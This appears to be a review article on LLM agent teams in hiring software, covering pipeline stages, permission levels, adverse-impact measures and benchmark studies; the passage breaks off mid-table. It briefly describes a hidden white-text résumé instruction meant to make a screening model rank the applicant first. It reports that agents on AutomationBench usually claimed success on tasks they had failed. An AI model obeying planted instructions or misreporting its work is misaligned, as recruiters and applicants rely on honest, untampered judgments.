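# Language-model agent teams in recruitment software: failures, human oversight and audit records

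## How agent teams work inside recruitment software

Employers use recruitment software to manage applications from the job posting to a hire or a rejection. Its central part is the applicant tracking system, which stores applications and moves each one through the stages of hiring. Older systems searched for keywords and applied fixed rules. In about 2023, researchers and companies began adding large language models, programs that can read a résumé, write a report on it or hold a conversation. Some of these models now work as agents, which means they choose their next step and use software tools, such as a calendar or an applicant database. An agent team is a group of agents with different roles that pass work to one another, often under a coordinating program.

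The company that builds or supplies the system is the vendor (EU law calls it the provider), and the employer that uses it on applicants is the deployer. The vendor determines what the software can do, and the deployer writes the job requirements and switches functions on or off. The law often gives them different duties.

Estimates of how many employers use such software are rough. Industry analyst Josh Bersin guesses that fewer than 5% of the more than one million employers with frontline staff, in sectors such as retail, transport and healthcare, have adopted it. His article, *Multi-Agent AI For Talent Acquisition Arrives*, warmly recommends the products.

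### Three designs behind the word "agent"

Companies and researchers use "agent" loosely, and the looseness hides large differences in what the software can do.

The simplest design is a single model call. The program sends the model one message containing the job description and the résumé, and gets one answer back. The requested form of judgment, called the decision interface, may be a yes or no, a score, a checklist or a comparison of several candidates. The model cannot look anything up or change a record. Lo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Hiring with LLMs* that a single call mixes reading, judging and explaining, which makes a bad score hard to trace. An employer can often change the scoring rules by rewriting the instructions in the message, so their further claim that new rules would require retraining the model is overstated.

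A fixed chain splits the job into several model calls and puts every application through them in an order the developer has set. One call turns the résumé into a structured record, the next scores the record, and another writes a summary.

In other systems, the model chooses its own steps. It receives a goal, a set of tools and the state of the case so far, then decides whether to search again, ask the applicant a question, hand the case to a person or book an interview. Two similar applications may therefore take different routes. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review organised around 40 works on recruitment AI, Zhao and Wei (2026) reserve the term "recruiting agent" for software of this kind, which excludes some well-known "agent" systems. They class the candidate-assessment system in *Agentic AI for Human Resources* (Yuksel, Anees and colleagues, 2026) as a fixed workflow,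 and the framework by Lo and colleagues looks much the same.

Some systems combine approaches. In *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, Filatova and Zelenchuk (2025) let a language model run the pipeline under strict constraints to make its output vary less, and leave the final decision to a person. Agents with more freedom can fail in more ways. Zhao and Wei point out that an agent with search tools can merge two people into one profile, rely on an outdated web page, or contact someone without approval.

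### One application, stage by stage

Rosa Lindqvist, an invented applicant, has kept a furniture maker's books for eleven years and also handled the wages for 60 people there. She wants to be a payroll specialist at a hospital group that uses an agent team for recruitment, and 500 people will apply for the job.

Sourcing starts before Rosa does anything. A sourcing agent reads the job description, the employer's database of past applicants and perhaps public web profiles. It then produces search criteria and a list of people to approach. If the deployer lets it send messages, it also affects who hears about the job. The posting lists hospital experience as "welcome". Zhao and Wei warn that software can silently turn a preference into a requirement. That mistake would keep Rosa off the list, and no later step could score her. She finds the job on a public board instead.

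The next step is résumé extraction, in which the software reads Rosa's file and produces a structured record. In the chain by Lo and colleagues, the record covers the position and its level, the applicant's self-evaluation, skills, work experience, basic information and education. This step need not change anything in the applicant tracking system, but it determines what information about her is available to every later step. Lo and colleagues want the model to infer missing details and recognise implicit skills. Such a guess may be right, but if the source documents do not support it, it is a fabrication, and nothing distinguishes it from a fact when it reaches the scoring step. When a detail is missing, such as the date on Rosa's payroll certificate, Zhao and Wei recommend that the software mark it "unknown" instead of counting it against her.

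The applicant's file may also contain an embedded instruction, which is text addressed to the model and meant to change its judgment. A typical example would be an instruction to rank this applicant first, written in white text on a white page. A recruiter would not see it, but the extraction step could read it with the rest of the file.

The system then scores Rosa, and her score helps determine whether her application goes forward to a person or to the next stage. In the chain by Lo and colleagues, the evaluator uses the extracted record and relevant passages from whatever the employer has uploaded about the job. To find those passages, the program converts the job query and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and computes their cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely the two vectors point the same way. Only passages with a similarity of at least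 0.3 go into the evaluator's prompt. The evaluator can award up to 4 points for work experience, 2 each for skills and education, and 1 each for self-evaluation and basic information. Rosa might get 2.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0, in that order, for a total of 6.8 out of 10. The same thin work history should earn more points for a would-be intern than for a would-be director. Lo and colleagues also use the résumés of outstanding past hires, so the scores can reflect a company's hiring habits as well as its needs.

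The last two components are a summariser and a formatter. In the summariser, sub-agents in the roles of chief executive, chief technology officer and HR officer debate Rosa's strengths and weaknesses and write feedback. The formatter turns the scores into a row of numbers for ranking software. Recruiters can review each step without opening the original résumé, which Lo and colleagues consider an advantage, but Rosa's recruiter would need the original to see that the extractor had dropped a job or invented a skill.

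Lo and colleagues compared the chain's scores with those of HR professionals on 105 anonymised résumés, mostly for HR jobs. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the chain's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, against 0.70 for a single call to the same model. The average error fell from 1.08 points to 0.90. But those correlations cover only candidates in the top and bottom tenth of the human scores, roughly 21 people. For the top and bottom fifth, the correlations are 0.70 for the chain and 0.67 for the single call, so the advantage nearly disappears. Both samples leave out the middle of the field, where a recruiter most needs help. The chain also had the retrieved hiring criteria, so the gain may come from better information rather than the division of labour. In a further test without the extractor, most correlations dropped a little, though one rose from 0.74 to 0.79.

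Yuksel and colleagues instead rank applicants through a series of small tournaments. In each one, the language model orders 5 to 10 candidates from strongest to weakest. Ordering 5 candidates gives 10 pairwise comparisons, and ordering 10 gives 45. A statistical method called the Plackett–Luce model then combines the orders from many groups. It gives each candidate a hidden strength and treats an order as a series of picks from those remaining, each with a probability proportional to strength. If three candidates have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the chance of exactly that order is 4/7 for the first pick times 2/3 for the second, or about 0.38. The program looks for the strengths that best fit all the orders so far, then picks the next group where the ranking is least certain, for example near the line between "shortlist" and "reject".

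Over 30 rounds on one pool of candidates, the ranking became stable, but it was not very close to the human experts' ranking. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the peak was 0.51 for the top tenth of the list and 0.57 for the top quarter. Yuksel and colleagues conclude that their rankings outperform traditional scoring, but they report no comparison with it. The tournament prompt also forbids explanations, to keep the answers short and stable. The reasons in an applicant's written report come from a different call to the model and may not be the reasons for her rank.

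The scheduling agent reads calendars and contact details, produces an invitation and changes the calendars of everyone involved. Besides this clerical work, something has to determine who gets an invitation. If the software books every applicant who meets the basic qualifications, the check on those qualifications is itself a selection stage. Rosa could be rejected at this stage for answering "no" when a chatbot asks whether she has worked in a hospital.

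At the interview, an agent may write questions for a person to ask, collect recorded answers or hold the conversation itself. It reads the job criteria and Rosa's replies and produces a transcript. It also shapes the evidence, since the file contains nothing on topics that were never raised. In the system by Yuksel and colleagues, one component writes questions for video answers and the software transcribes the replies. It is unclear what else the system does with the video. The paper's description of the architecture includes analysis of facial expressions, vocal tone and body language, but according to its discussion section, the system cannot yet interpret tone of voice or full-body language. This matters especially for disabled candidates, because a review cited by Zhao and Wei found that assumptions about voice, gaze and emotion can penalise them.

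The assessment component that Yuksel and colleagues built writes an evaluation based on the CV, transcripts, chats and HR notes. Another component has already written the criteria for the job, often 12 to 20 of them. The evaluation rates the candidate Low, Medium or High on each criterion, with a justification, and ends with a recommendation and a confidence indicator. It changes no record by itself, but it may be all that a busy manager reads about Rosa.

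Yuksel and colleagues report that 87% of the ratings fell within one level of a human expert's. On a three-level scale, this test is very easy to pass, because a rating fails only if it is Low where the expert's is High, or the reverse. Random ratings would pass 78% of the time if all three levels were equally common, and a system that always answered Medium would pass every time.

In the last step, an agent with write access reads the evaluation and the employer's rules, then changes the applicant's status in the applicant tracking system from "in review" to "interview", "offer" or "not selected". That change may trigger an email. If Rosa later asks what happened, the answer depends on the decision record, which consists of the stored evidence, rules, versions, outputs, approvals and actions that let someone reconstruct a single hiring decision.

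### What vendors offer

Companies already sell products that handle many of these stages. Their sales and support documentation describes what the products do, but it is not evidence that they do it well.

Workday's (2026) datasheet for its recruiting agents describes a division of labour close to the one in Rosa's story. The Recruiting & Mobility Agent finds past applicants and current employees who suit a new opening and grades candidates against the job requirements. The Candidate Experience Agent helps people apply by text message or on the careers site, screens them for basic qualifications and automatically books interviews for those who qualify. Workday advertises a 97% reduction in interview scheduling time but gives no sample size or comparison group. In a separate datasheet, Workday (2026) presents HiredScore, the grading product, as augmenting human decisions.

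Much of how the software works depends on settings that the deployer controls. Workday's HiredScore manual (2026) lists switches for grading, for the actions a hiring manager may take and for "mass actions" on the profiles of suggested candidates. New settings override old ones, including custom rules and filters. To explain an old grade, an employer therefore needs to know which settings applied when it was given.

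Dayforce, another HR software company, also grades people as they apply. According to Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025), recruiters see the grade together with a report card, and the grading AI draws on the employer's own hiring practices. Only external candidates get a grade, and the system does not display one for New York City residents because of the city's legal requirements. Employers can turn grading on or off with one setting (*Configure the Candidate Grade Enabled Client Property*, 2026).

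Oracle offers a much narrower tool. In Oracle's *Inbox Response Agent to Answer Candidate Emails*, the agent answers a candidate's questions from documents the employer has uploaded. It replies only to the candidate's first email, and only if that email contains five questions or fewer. Later messages go to the recruiter.

LinkedIn's hiring assistant comes closer to a full agent team, though this account comes from the trade press rather than LinkedIn's documentation. VentureBeat's *What enterprise leaders can learn from LinkedIn's success with AI agents* reports a talk by LinkedIn's chief AI officer, Deepak Agarwal, who described a supervisor agent that directs specialised agents for intake and sourcing.

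### Permission to act

Zhao and Wei distinguish a system's capabilities from its permissions, because a capable model with no access to anything can do less harm than a simple one that can send email. They sort permissions into four levels.

| Level | What the software may do | Example from Rosa's application |
|---|---|---|
| P0, observe | Read information without recommending anything | Report how many payroll applications await review |
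| P1, recommend | Score, rank or suggest | Put Rosa 143rd of 500 |
| P2, prepare | Draft an outside action and wait for approval | Write a rejection email for the recruiter to send |
| P3, execute | Carry out the action | Send the email and close the application |

Of the 40 works in the review, 27 stop at recommending and only 2 reach execution. Zhao and Wei chose the works for contrast, so the split doesn't represent the market. Oracle's email agent and Workday's scheduler both execute within tight limits. A product can also move down a level. Zhao and Wei cite the job site Indeed, which paused a mode that sent job seekers' applications automatically and kept the one in which people review each draft first.

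Software may have permission to act without having authority over the hiring decision. For example, it can conduct a whole interview at the "execute" level while a recruiter still chooses whom to hire. Zhao and Wei found no work establishing that a system can safely make the final employment decision alone.

The natural place for a human checkpoint is between "prepare" and "execute". The process stops there until a person has checked, corrected or approved the output. If the software carries on regardless, a recruiter's ability to look into Rosa's file does not count as a checkpoint. Even when the process does stop, the check can fail through automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Zhao and Wei propose, as a design to test, that reviewers see the sources behind each claim, the filters already applied and the exact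 action awaiting approval, and that they have the power to override it.

### How a low rank becomes a rejection

Suppose the hospital group allows its software only to recommend. The software ranks Rosa 143rd, and the recruiter opens the first 20 files, finds enough good people and fills the job. Rosa is out of the running, along with everyone else below 20th place (96% of the field), although nobody decided to reject her and the software had no permission to do so. *Stop gaslighting job seekers* (2026), an opinion piece on the University of Miami's careers site, uses the same numbers to argue that "ranking is rejection" in such cases, even if a person could have scrolled further down.

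A recruiter with 500 applications and time to read 20 would leave most of them unread under any system, and reading them in order of arrival would have little to do with merit. But the ranking determines whose applications go unread, so an error in it has the same effect as a mistaken rejection. Zhao and Wei similarly point out that even a perfect final ranking cannot help a qualified candidate whom an earlier step in the pipeline left out.

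An outsider can therefore learn little from the permission level alone about how much power the software has. The number of files recruiters open and any routine for sampling the lower ranks matter just as much. A checkpoint that covers only the top 20 would miss a mistake about Rosa.

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

Adverse impact means that a selection procedure passes one group at a substantially lower rate than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software puts forward 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20, and the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67.

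In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is general evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.67 is below that threshold, and the software would have had to put forward 24 women to reach it.

Falling short gives an investigator a reason to look further, but it does not prove discrimination. Zhao and Wei note that under the US guidelines, an employer must show that the procedure is valid for the job if adverse impact is found. The ratio also does not account for chance. If men and women had the same underlying odds, a gap of ten points in either direction would still turn up in roughly one in ten samples of this size. With 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the ratio is again 0.67, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Nor does the ratio show what caused the gap. A paired-résumé audit, which changes one detail such as the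 name and compares the outcomes, is better suited to showing whether that detail affected the result.

A ratio above 0.80 can also hide bias, for example when it averages results across different jobs. *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Suppose such a tool selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and 20 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. Each group has 60 selections out of 200 overall, a ratio of 1.0, but within each job the less selected group's rate is half the other's, a ratio of 0.5.

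Checking each stage of a pipeline separately can also miss a gap between men and women. If women pass extraction and scoring, the qualification check and the interview each at 0.9 times the men's rate, every stage meets the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

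## Controlled tests of agent teams and multi-stage hiring pipelines

Small error rates build up along a pipeline, as small gaps in pass rates do. Suppose an application goes through extraction, scoring, an interview evaluation and a status change, and each stage handles 95% of files correctly. If errors at different stages are independent and nobody corrects them, about 81% of files (0.95⁴) will have no errors. The other 19%, or about 93 of the 500 applications for Rosa's job, would have at least one. To get 95% of files through without an error, each stage would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

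Real errors are not independent, because later stages build on the output of earlier ones. If the extractor in the chain by Lo and colleagues leaves out that Rosa handled wages for 60 people, the evaluator takes points off for missing payroll experience, and the summariser writes feedback about the gap. The three outputs agree, so nothing in them would make a recruiter suspicious. A fabrication can spread the same way, and Zhao and Wei point out that a well-written report at the end cannot repair it.

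The 19% figure depends on how often different stages make errors on the same files. If each stage gets 5% of files wrong and the errors always fall on the same files, only 5% of applicants have a faulty file, but every stage gets those files wrong. If the errors never fall on the same file, 20% of applicants have a faulty one. A developer who tests each stage separately, on correct input, would measure a 5% error rate for the last stage. In use, that stage also receives input containing earlier mistakes, and up to 19% of its outputs could be wrong.

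Later stages can also correct errors, for instance if the scoring step reads the original résumé alongside the extracted record. The arithmetic therefore cannot give the error rate of a real pipeline. Measuring that rate requires running the pipeline on prepared cases and checking the results, which few researchers have done for hiring.

### Fabrication in a résumé pipeline

In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) tested a three-stage pipeline that rewrites a résumé to suit a job description, writes interview questions based on the new version, and gives feedback on the candidate's answers. Candidates and recruiters who coach them use tools like this.

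The test used ten synthetic résumés without names or contact details. Takano paired each one with two job descriptions, one a close match and the other a stretch. Each résumé had a list of all the claims it contained and another of plausible items it lacked, such as a certificate or a software tool. Each job description also asked for one thing the candidate lacked, as bait. Takano ran the 20 pairs three times in each of three conditions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 180 runs.

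In the plain condition, the stages ran automatically with an ordinary prompt that neither encouraged nor forbade invention. The guardrail condition added strict rules to the rewriting prompt, including bans on adding unsupported material and upgrading a candidate's skill level. The checkpoint condition used the plain prompt, but the pipeline stopped after the rewrite until a reviewer had corrected the text against the list of claims. It stopped again after the interview questions.

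Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, then checked the rewritten résumés for fabrications, which ranged from inventing names to removing the word "basic" before a skill. Takano reviewed 20 of its verdicts by hand and, after settling the disagreements, counted 18 as correct.

| Condition | Résumés with at least one fabrication | Fabrications per résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 96.7% (58 of 60) | 6.80 |
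| Prompt guardrail | 50.0% (30 of 60) | 0.92 |
| Human checkpoint | 75.0% (45 of 60) | 2.82 |
| Newer model, plain prompt | 90.0% (18 of 20) | 4.65 |

The percentages count a résumé with one small error the same as a résumé with a dozen fabrications, so the last column is more informative. The guardrail did better than the reviewer in both columns, although the gap between 50% and 75% could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The comparison is also uneven, because the checkpoint condition used the plain prompt, so the reviewer started from text with 6.88 fabrications per résumé. An employer could easily use the guardrail and the reviewer together, but Takano left testing this for a later experiment.

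The two measures caught different errors. Under the guardrail, the model invented no identities and dropped no qualifiers, and most of the remaining errors were new claims that the prompt had explicitly forbidden. The reviewer was slightly better at removing suggestions that the candidate met the planted requirement, probably because its instructions ended with a check of every job requirement. These suggestions appeared in 47% of the rewritten résumés before review and about 2% afterwards, compared with 5% under the guardrail.

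The reviewer was much less reliable on subtler errors. The counts in this table come from the 60 résumés in the checkpoint condition. The examples are invented and use a candidate named Rosa.

| Type of fabrication | What it could look like | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | A made-up name at the top of the page | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Item from the list of absent things | A payroll certificate she never earned | 47 | 14 | 70% |
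| Altered claim | Wages for 60 people become wages for 600 | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifier | "Basic" knowledge of a program becomes knowledge of it | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| New unsupported claim | She "led the move to a new payroll system" | 244 | 111 | 55% |

The review removed all fabrications from only 14 of the 58 résumés that contained them. One résumé that had no errors before the review had one afterwards. The reviewer also let one résumé through unreviewed and made two more mistakes at the checkpoint for interview questions. These errors occurred even though the reviewer had a written protocol, a fixed order of checks and a limit of about two and a half hours per session.

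Takano was the only reviewer, so the result can't support any general claim about how well people catch fabrications. Takano suggests that the result is probably a lower bound, since software that highlights changes would help reviewers catch dropped qualifiers and new claims. But Takano also had a complete list of true claims and knew that the experiment was about fabrication, advantages that a recruiter lacks. A recruiter who tends to accept the software's output would probably catch fewer fabrications.

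The risk seems to be higher for people whose careers span different fields. The four résumés out of ten that combined two specialties averaged 7.9 fabrications before any correction, against 6.1 for the rest. Changes to a person's stated role or scope of work rose with the distance between the fields, from 12 for a designer who also did front-end programming to 36 for a German lawyer who had moved into localisation. There was only one résumé at each distance, so this pattern needs further research.

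Gemini also scored the rewrites for usefulness, regardless of whether they were true. For fit with the job, it gave the plain pipeline's versions 4.88 out of 5 and the guardrail's 4.55. Part of that advantage came from invented qualifications. A recruiter who sees only the rewritten résumé could be misled in the same way into preferring the candidate with the most invented qualifications.

Claude Fable 5, the newer model in the test, ran once on each of the 20 pairs with the plain prompt. It invented no identities and fabricated less per résumé than Sonnet 4.6, but 18 of its 20 résumés contained something unsupported. Takano's results do not cover the versions of Fable that Anthropic has released since.

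It is unclear how much of this applies to employers' screening software. The task was to make a résumé fit a job description, which encourages embellishment. An extraction step doesn't tailor the résumé, although Lo and colleagues do want theirs to infer missing details. The 96.7% figure therefore can't be taken as the rate at which screening tools invent facts about applicants. Real résumés are also messier than synthetic ones, which could raise or lower the rate.

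All the published results concern the first stage. Takano expects an invented certificate to turn up later as the premise of an interview question, which is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. No controlled hiring test appears to have planted a mistake at the extraction stage and counted how many scores, evaluations and rejections changed as a result. The central concern, that errors carry over from one hiring stage to the next, therefore rests mostly on reasoning.

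### One call against two agents

In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) asked whether replacing a single model call with two agents changes which applicants get through. They took 200 real job postings from LinkedIn and constructed three résumés for each, giving 600 pairs. The strong résumés cover at least 80% of the required skills, the borderline ones cover about 60%, and the weak ones come from an unsuitable field or level of seniority.

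In the one-call procedure, the model reads both documents and gives two scores between 0 and 1, one from the employer's perspective and one from the candidate's. The application passes if their average is at least 0.75, so a high score from one perspective can make up for a lower one from the other.

In the two-agent procedure, one agent sees only the résumé and speaks for the candidate, and the other sees only the job posting and speaks for the employer. They exchange messages, and the employer's agent asks about requirements that remain open. Both scores change during the conversation, and fixed rules determine when it ends. In this procedure, a high score on one side cannot make up for a low score on the other, and no application can pass before the third round. Borderline cases took a median of eight model calls to decide. The program also rejects an application without any conversation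 if the résumé lists fewer than 10% of the required skills by name. This removed 203 of the 600 pairs, nearly all of them weak.

Two-agent screening let more applications through. The pass rate rose from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5 and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Claude Opus 4.7. The increase came from the borderline group. When Gao and Jiang ran both procedures three times on 191 borderline pairs, the pass rate rose from 4.5% to 26.2% with GPT-5.5 and from 6.5% to 16.1% with Opus 4.7.

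With Opus 4.7, two-agent screening passed nine more applications overall, adding 24 and removing 15. Ten of the 15 were strong résumés. A more lenient cutoff alone can't explain the removals, because it can only add applications.

Gao and Jiang lowered the cutoff on the stored one-call scores to 0.590 for GPT-5.5 and 0.575 for Opus 4.7, so that the two procedures passed a similar number of applications. They then measured how far the two lists of successful applications agreed using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of applications on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists have an overlap of 1. If one procedure passes Rosa, Ben, Carla and Dev, and the other passes Carla, Dev, Eli and Fay, two of the six people are on both lists, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

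Some disagreement is inevitable, because a language model can answer differently each time it runs. Gao and Jiang therefore also compared each procedure with its own repeat runs.

| Lists compared | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One call and its repeat runs | 0.74–0.87 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Two agents and their repeat runs | 0.66–0.71 | 0.57–0.75 |
| One call and two agents | 0.35–0.43 | 0.35–0.41 |

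The two procedures differ from each other far more than repeated runs of either one do. An overlap of 0.4 between two equally long lists means that about 43% of the people on one are missing from the other. Gao and Jiang also tried every other cutoff on the one-call average, and none reproduced the set of applications that two-agent screening passed consistently. The best overlap was 0.44 for GPT-5.5 and 0.36 for Opus 4.7. A vendor that switched procedures and checked only that the number of passes stayed the same would miss a large change in who reaches a recruiter.

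#### Would the same person pass again?

A borderline application can pass screening in one run and fail in another. With GPT-5.5, 64 of the 191 borderline applications passed two-agent screening in at least one of three runs, and 28 of those 64 (44%) also failed at least once. For the one-call procedure at the matched cutoff, 15 of the 58 that passed at least once (26%) also failed at least once. With Opus 4.7, the shares were 51% for two-agent screening and 33% for the one-call procedure. An employer normally screens each application once, so it would not see this variation.

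There is only weak evidence that two-agent screening is less repeatable than the one-call procedure. Over the whole borderline group, the difference in mixed results was on the edge of statistical significance for GPT-5.5 (p = 0.053) and well short of it for Opus 4.7 (p = 0.26). At its original cutoff, the one-call procedure looked much more consistent, with mixed results for only 2 of the 191 applications under GPT-5.5. However, it rejected nearly everyone in this group, which by itself makes results consistent.

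Gao and Jiang then took the applications that had passed all three runs and ran them three more times. Of those that two-agent screening had consistently passed, 45 of 56 (80%) passed all three new runs, compared with 60 of 71 (85%) for one-call screening. Two-agent screening passed 34 of the 36 applications that both procedures had consistently passed in all three new runs, but only 11 of the 20 that it alone had consistently passed. One-call screening showed no such drop. Gao and Jiang warn that the groups may differ in difficulty, and 20 cases is a small sample. Still, applicants whom two-agent screening passes and one-call screening would have rejected may owe their place partly to luck.

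The two procedures had also disagreed on 21 strong applications, but only six of those disagreements held in every repeated run. In 13 of the other 15, the two-agent decision was the one that changed.

#### Why the study cannot say which procedure hires better

A higher pass rate could mean that the candidate's agent brought out real qualifications that a single call had missed, or that it argued well for people who would have done the job badly. Gao and Jiang cannot tell which, because there were no real applicants, interviews or job results. Their "strong" label describes how a résumé was built to match a posting, so the rejection of ten strong résumés does not prove ten mistakes. GPT-5.5 also wrote the résumés that it later judged.

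The cause of the difference is equally uncertain, because the two procedures differ in what each agent can read, the number of calls, the rules for combining scores and the initial skills check. A fairer test of the conversation's effect would give a single agent the same number of calls and the same decision rules. The résumés also carry no controlled demographic details, so the test doesn't measure discrimination.

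### Does dividing the work help?

Lo and colleagues reported that their chain agreed with HR professionals more than a single call did, but the chain also had more information. *RecruitBench*, a student project at Stanford by Sood, separates the effect of the chain from that of the extra information somewhat better. Sood collected records of 1,594 candidates whom recruiters had put forward for 18 startup jobs, including who reached an interview. These outcomes are the companies' real decisions, which don't show who would have done well.

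In one experiment, GPT-5.2 scored a résumé against 18 jobs, either in one long prompt or in parallel batches of six. Batching raised recall, the share of known good matches that scored at least 7 out of 10, from 0.244 to 0.512. Models can overlook items in the middle of a long prompt, and their answers may depend on the order of the items, which may explain the gain. Precision, the share of high scores that were good matches, stayed at about 0.29. This is close to the 31% of all candidates who reached an interview, so a high score was of little use to a recruiter. Batching also improved ranking quality from 0.483 to 0.567, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

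Giving the model better information also helped. When GPT-5.2 predicted whether a candidate would get an interview, it scored 0.620 on the same measure with only a basic prompt, and 0.685 with examples of previously accepted candidates and a profile of the hiring manager drawn from a conversation about the job. This gives some support to the suspicion that the chain by Lo and colleagues did better because of the retrieved hiring criteria. Neither of Sood's experiments used agents with separate roles, so the value of those roles in screening remains unproven.

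Outside recruitment, dividing work among agents can make results worse. In *ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM*, Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,150 office tasks in a simulated company, including HR and calendar tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4%. Splitting tasks among several agents still left many unfinished and sometimes lowered the success rate, because each step depended on the result of the one before. Step-by-step plans written by human experts raised the success rate by 14 to 35 percentage points, so planning was the weak point for these models, which are now old.

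### Agents that change calendars and records

A person may still catch a bad score caused by a screening error, but an agent with permission to act can send an email or delete a calendar entry before anyone checks. Researchers usually test such agents by building a simulated company, giving the agent an instruction and inspecting what it did to the data.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), built for the automation company Zapier, tests agents in 47 simulated applications across six business areas, including HR. In one sample task, two meetings are scheduled for the same time. The agent must find the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, work out that the meeting with the chief technology officer takes priority, mark the other as rescheduled, and then post a notice in the right channel. An outside partner emails to request the opposite result, but under the company's rules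 the agent must ignore such requests. It must also leave similar meetings on the calendars unchanged. An interview scheduler could face a similar mix of company rules, crowded calendars and outside requests.

In April 2026, no model completed more than 10% of the AutomationBench tasks. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the top HR score on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, at 43.3%. This was the lowest top score of the six areas; the best models reached 68% in marketing and operations. The HR tasks are not limited to recruitment, and the leaderboard includes no explanation of why they are harder.

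Shepard and Salimans deliberately made the tasks difficult, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary office work. On a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even a small model scored 97%. Zapier's grading also gives no credit for partly completed tasks, whereas *AutomationBench-AA*, a separate run of the benchmark by Artificial Analysis, gives credit for each objective within a task. The leading models completed about 94% of objectives, but the best score fell to 79.3% when objectives counted only if the agent had broken no rules. For a hiring agent, breaking a rule, such as by sending interviewers' notes to the wrong person, could matter more than leaving work unfinished.

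The most worrying result for employers is Shepard and Salimans's finding that when the leading models of spring 2026 failed a task, they usually reported success. Claude Opus did so in 72% of failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. In a typical case, an agent handled only some of a list of 12 emails, then summarised the job as done. A recruiter who relied on such a summary would believe that every candidate had received an invitation.

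Agents also need to recognise when they should do nothing. Malay and colleagues included 30 tasks that were impossible or against company policy. The best model cleanly refused these tasks 53.9% of the time, and in the other cases it could leave unwanted changes in the company's data.

Scheduling is harder still when each person has a separate agent. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents a private calendar each and had them arrange five meetings one after another, with three participants per meeting. A meeting counted only if all three agents entered it for the same time and earlier meetings still matched across participants' calendars. Although every task had a solution, the agents placed only 77% to 93% of meetings, depending on the model and the type of task.

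Even when the agents scheduled a meeting successfully, they often moved more existing appointments than necessary, and sending more messages did not reliably reduce the disruption. In tasks where every appointment was equally disruptive to move, DeepSeek V4 Pro caused the least unnecessary disruption but revealed the most about its user's calendar. Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least but scheduled the fewest meetings. The teams mixed different models, so each model's scores partly reflect its partners.

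An employer's scheduler usually has an easier task than the one in *CalBench*, because it can read all the interviewers' calendars at once. *CalBench* would become more relevant if applicants began sending their own agents to negotiate interview times.

None of these tests includes a job applicant. The recruitment part of *xbench* (2025), a benchmark for professional work, covers tasks such as finding suitable companies and people. It leaves out communication with candidates because information gathering is easier to measure. Two works in Zhao and Wei's review reach the "execute" level. One covers a chat agent that tries to obtain candidates' contact details, and the other covers an agent that conducts voice interviews. Workday describes a chatbot that arranges interviews for Workday's own recruiters after they have verified a candidate, but this is a vendor's customer story with no comparison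 group or error count.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a controlled test of an agent that books interviews with applicants, changes their status in an applicant tracking system or sends rejections. No one seems to have published a controlled test of a complete agent team that takes an application from sourcing to a decision, either. Researchers could use existing methods to run such tests. They could fill a simulated tracking system with invented applicants, let the agents work, and check who got an interview, who got a rejection and whether the stored reasons were true.

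## Tests of scoring, permissions and manipulated résumés

Researchers have tested the scoring step far more often than whole agent teams. Scores are hard to check because nobody knows for certain which applicants would have done the job best. Lo et al. and Sood compared scores with human judgments, which can also be wrong.

### Résumé pairs with a known right answer

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this problem by building pairs of résumés in which the right answer follows from two rules. If one candidate has all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more, the screener should prefer that candidate. If both have the same relevant qualifications, the screener should treat them as equal, whatever their names or hobbies.

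Suppose a payroll job calls for bookkeeping, payroll experience and hospital experience. Rosa has the first two and Ben has only bookkeeping, so a valid screener must rank Rosa above Ben. Carla has bookkeeping and hospital experience. Rosa and Carla each have a qualification the other lacks, so the rules don't determine who should rank higher. The test doesn't cover such choices, though recruiters often face them.

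Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions for 25 job titles, mostly in technology and sales, and used language models to extract the required and preferred qualifications. For each job, a model wrote a base résumé that met the requirements exactly. The researchers made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. To create pairs of equally qualified candidates, a model reworded the base résumé, and the two copies carried names or awards that suggested different demographic groups. Nine models then judged a total of 6,809 pairs. In the main test, they could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

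The table shows how often six of the models gave the right answer. Where there is a range, the lower figure is for résumés written by Claude and the higher one for résumés written by Gemini. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart | Equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
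| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
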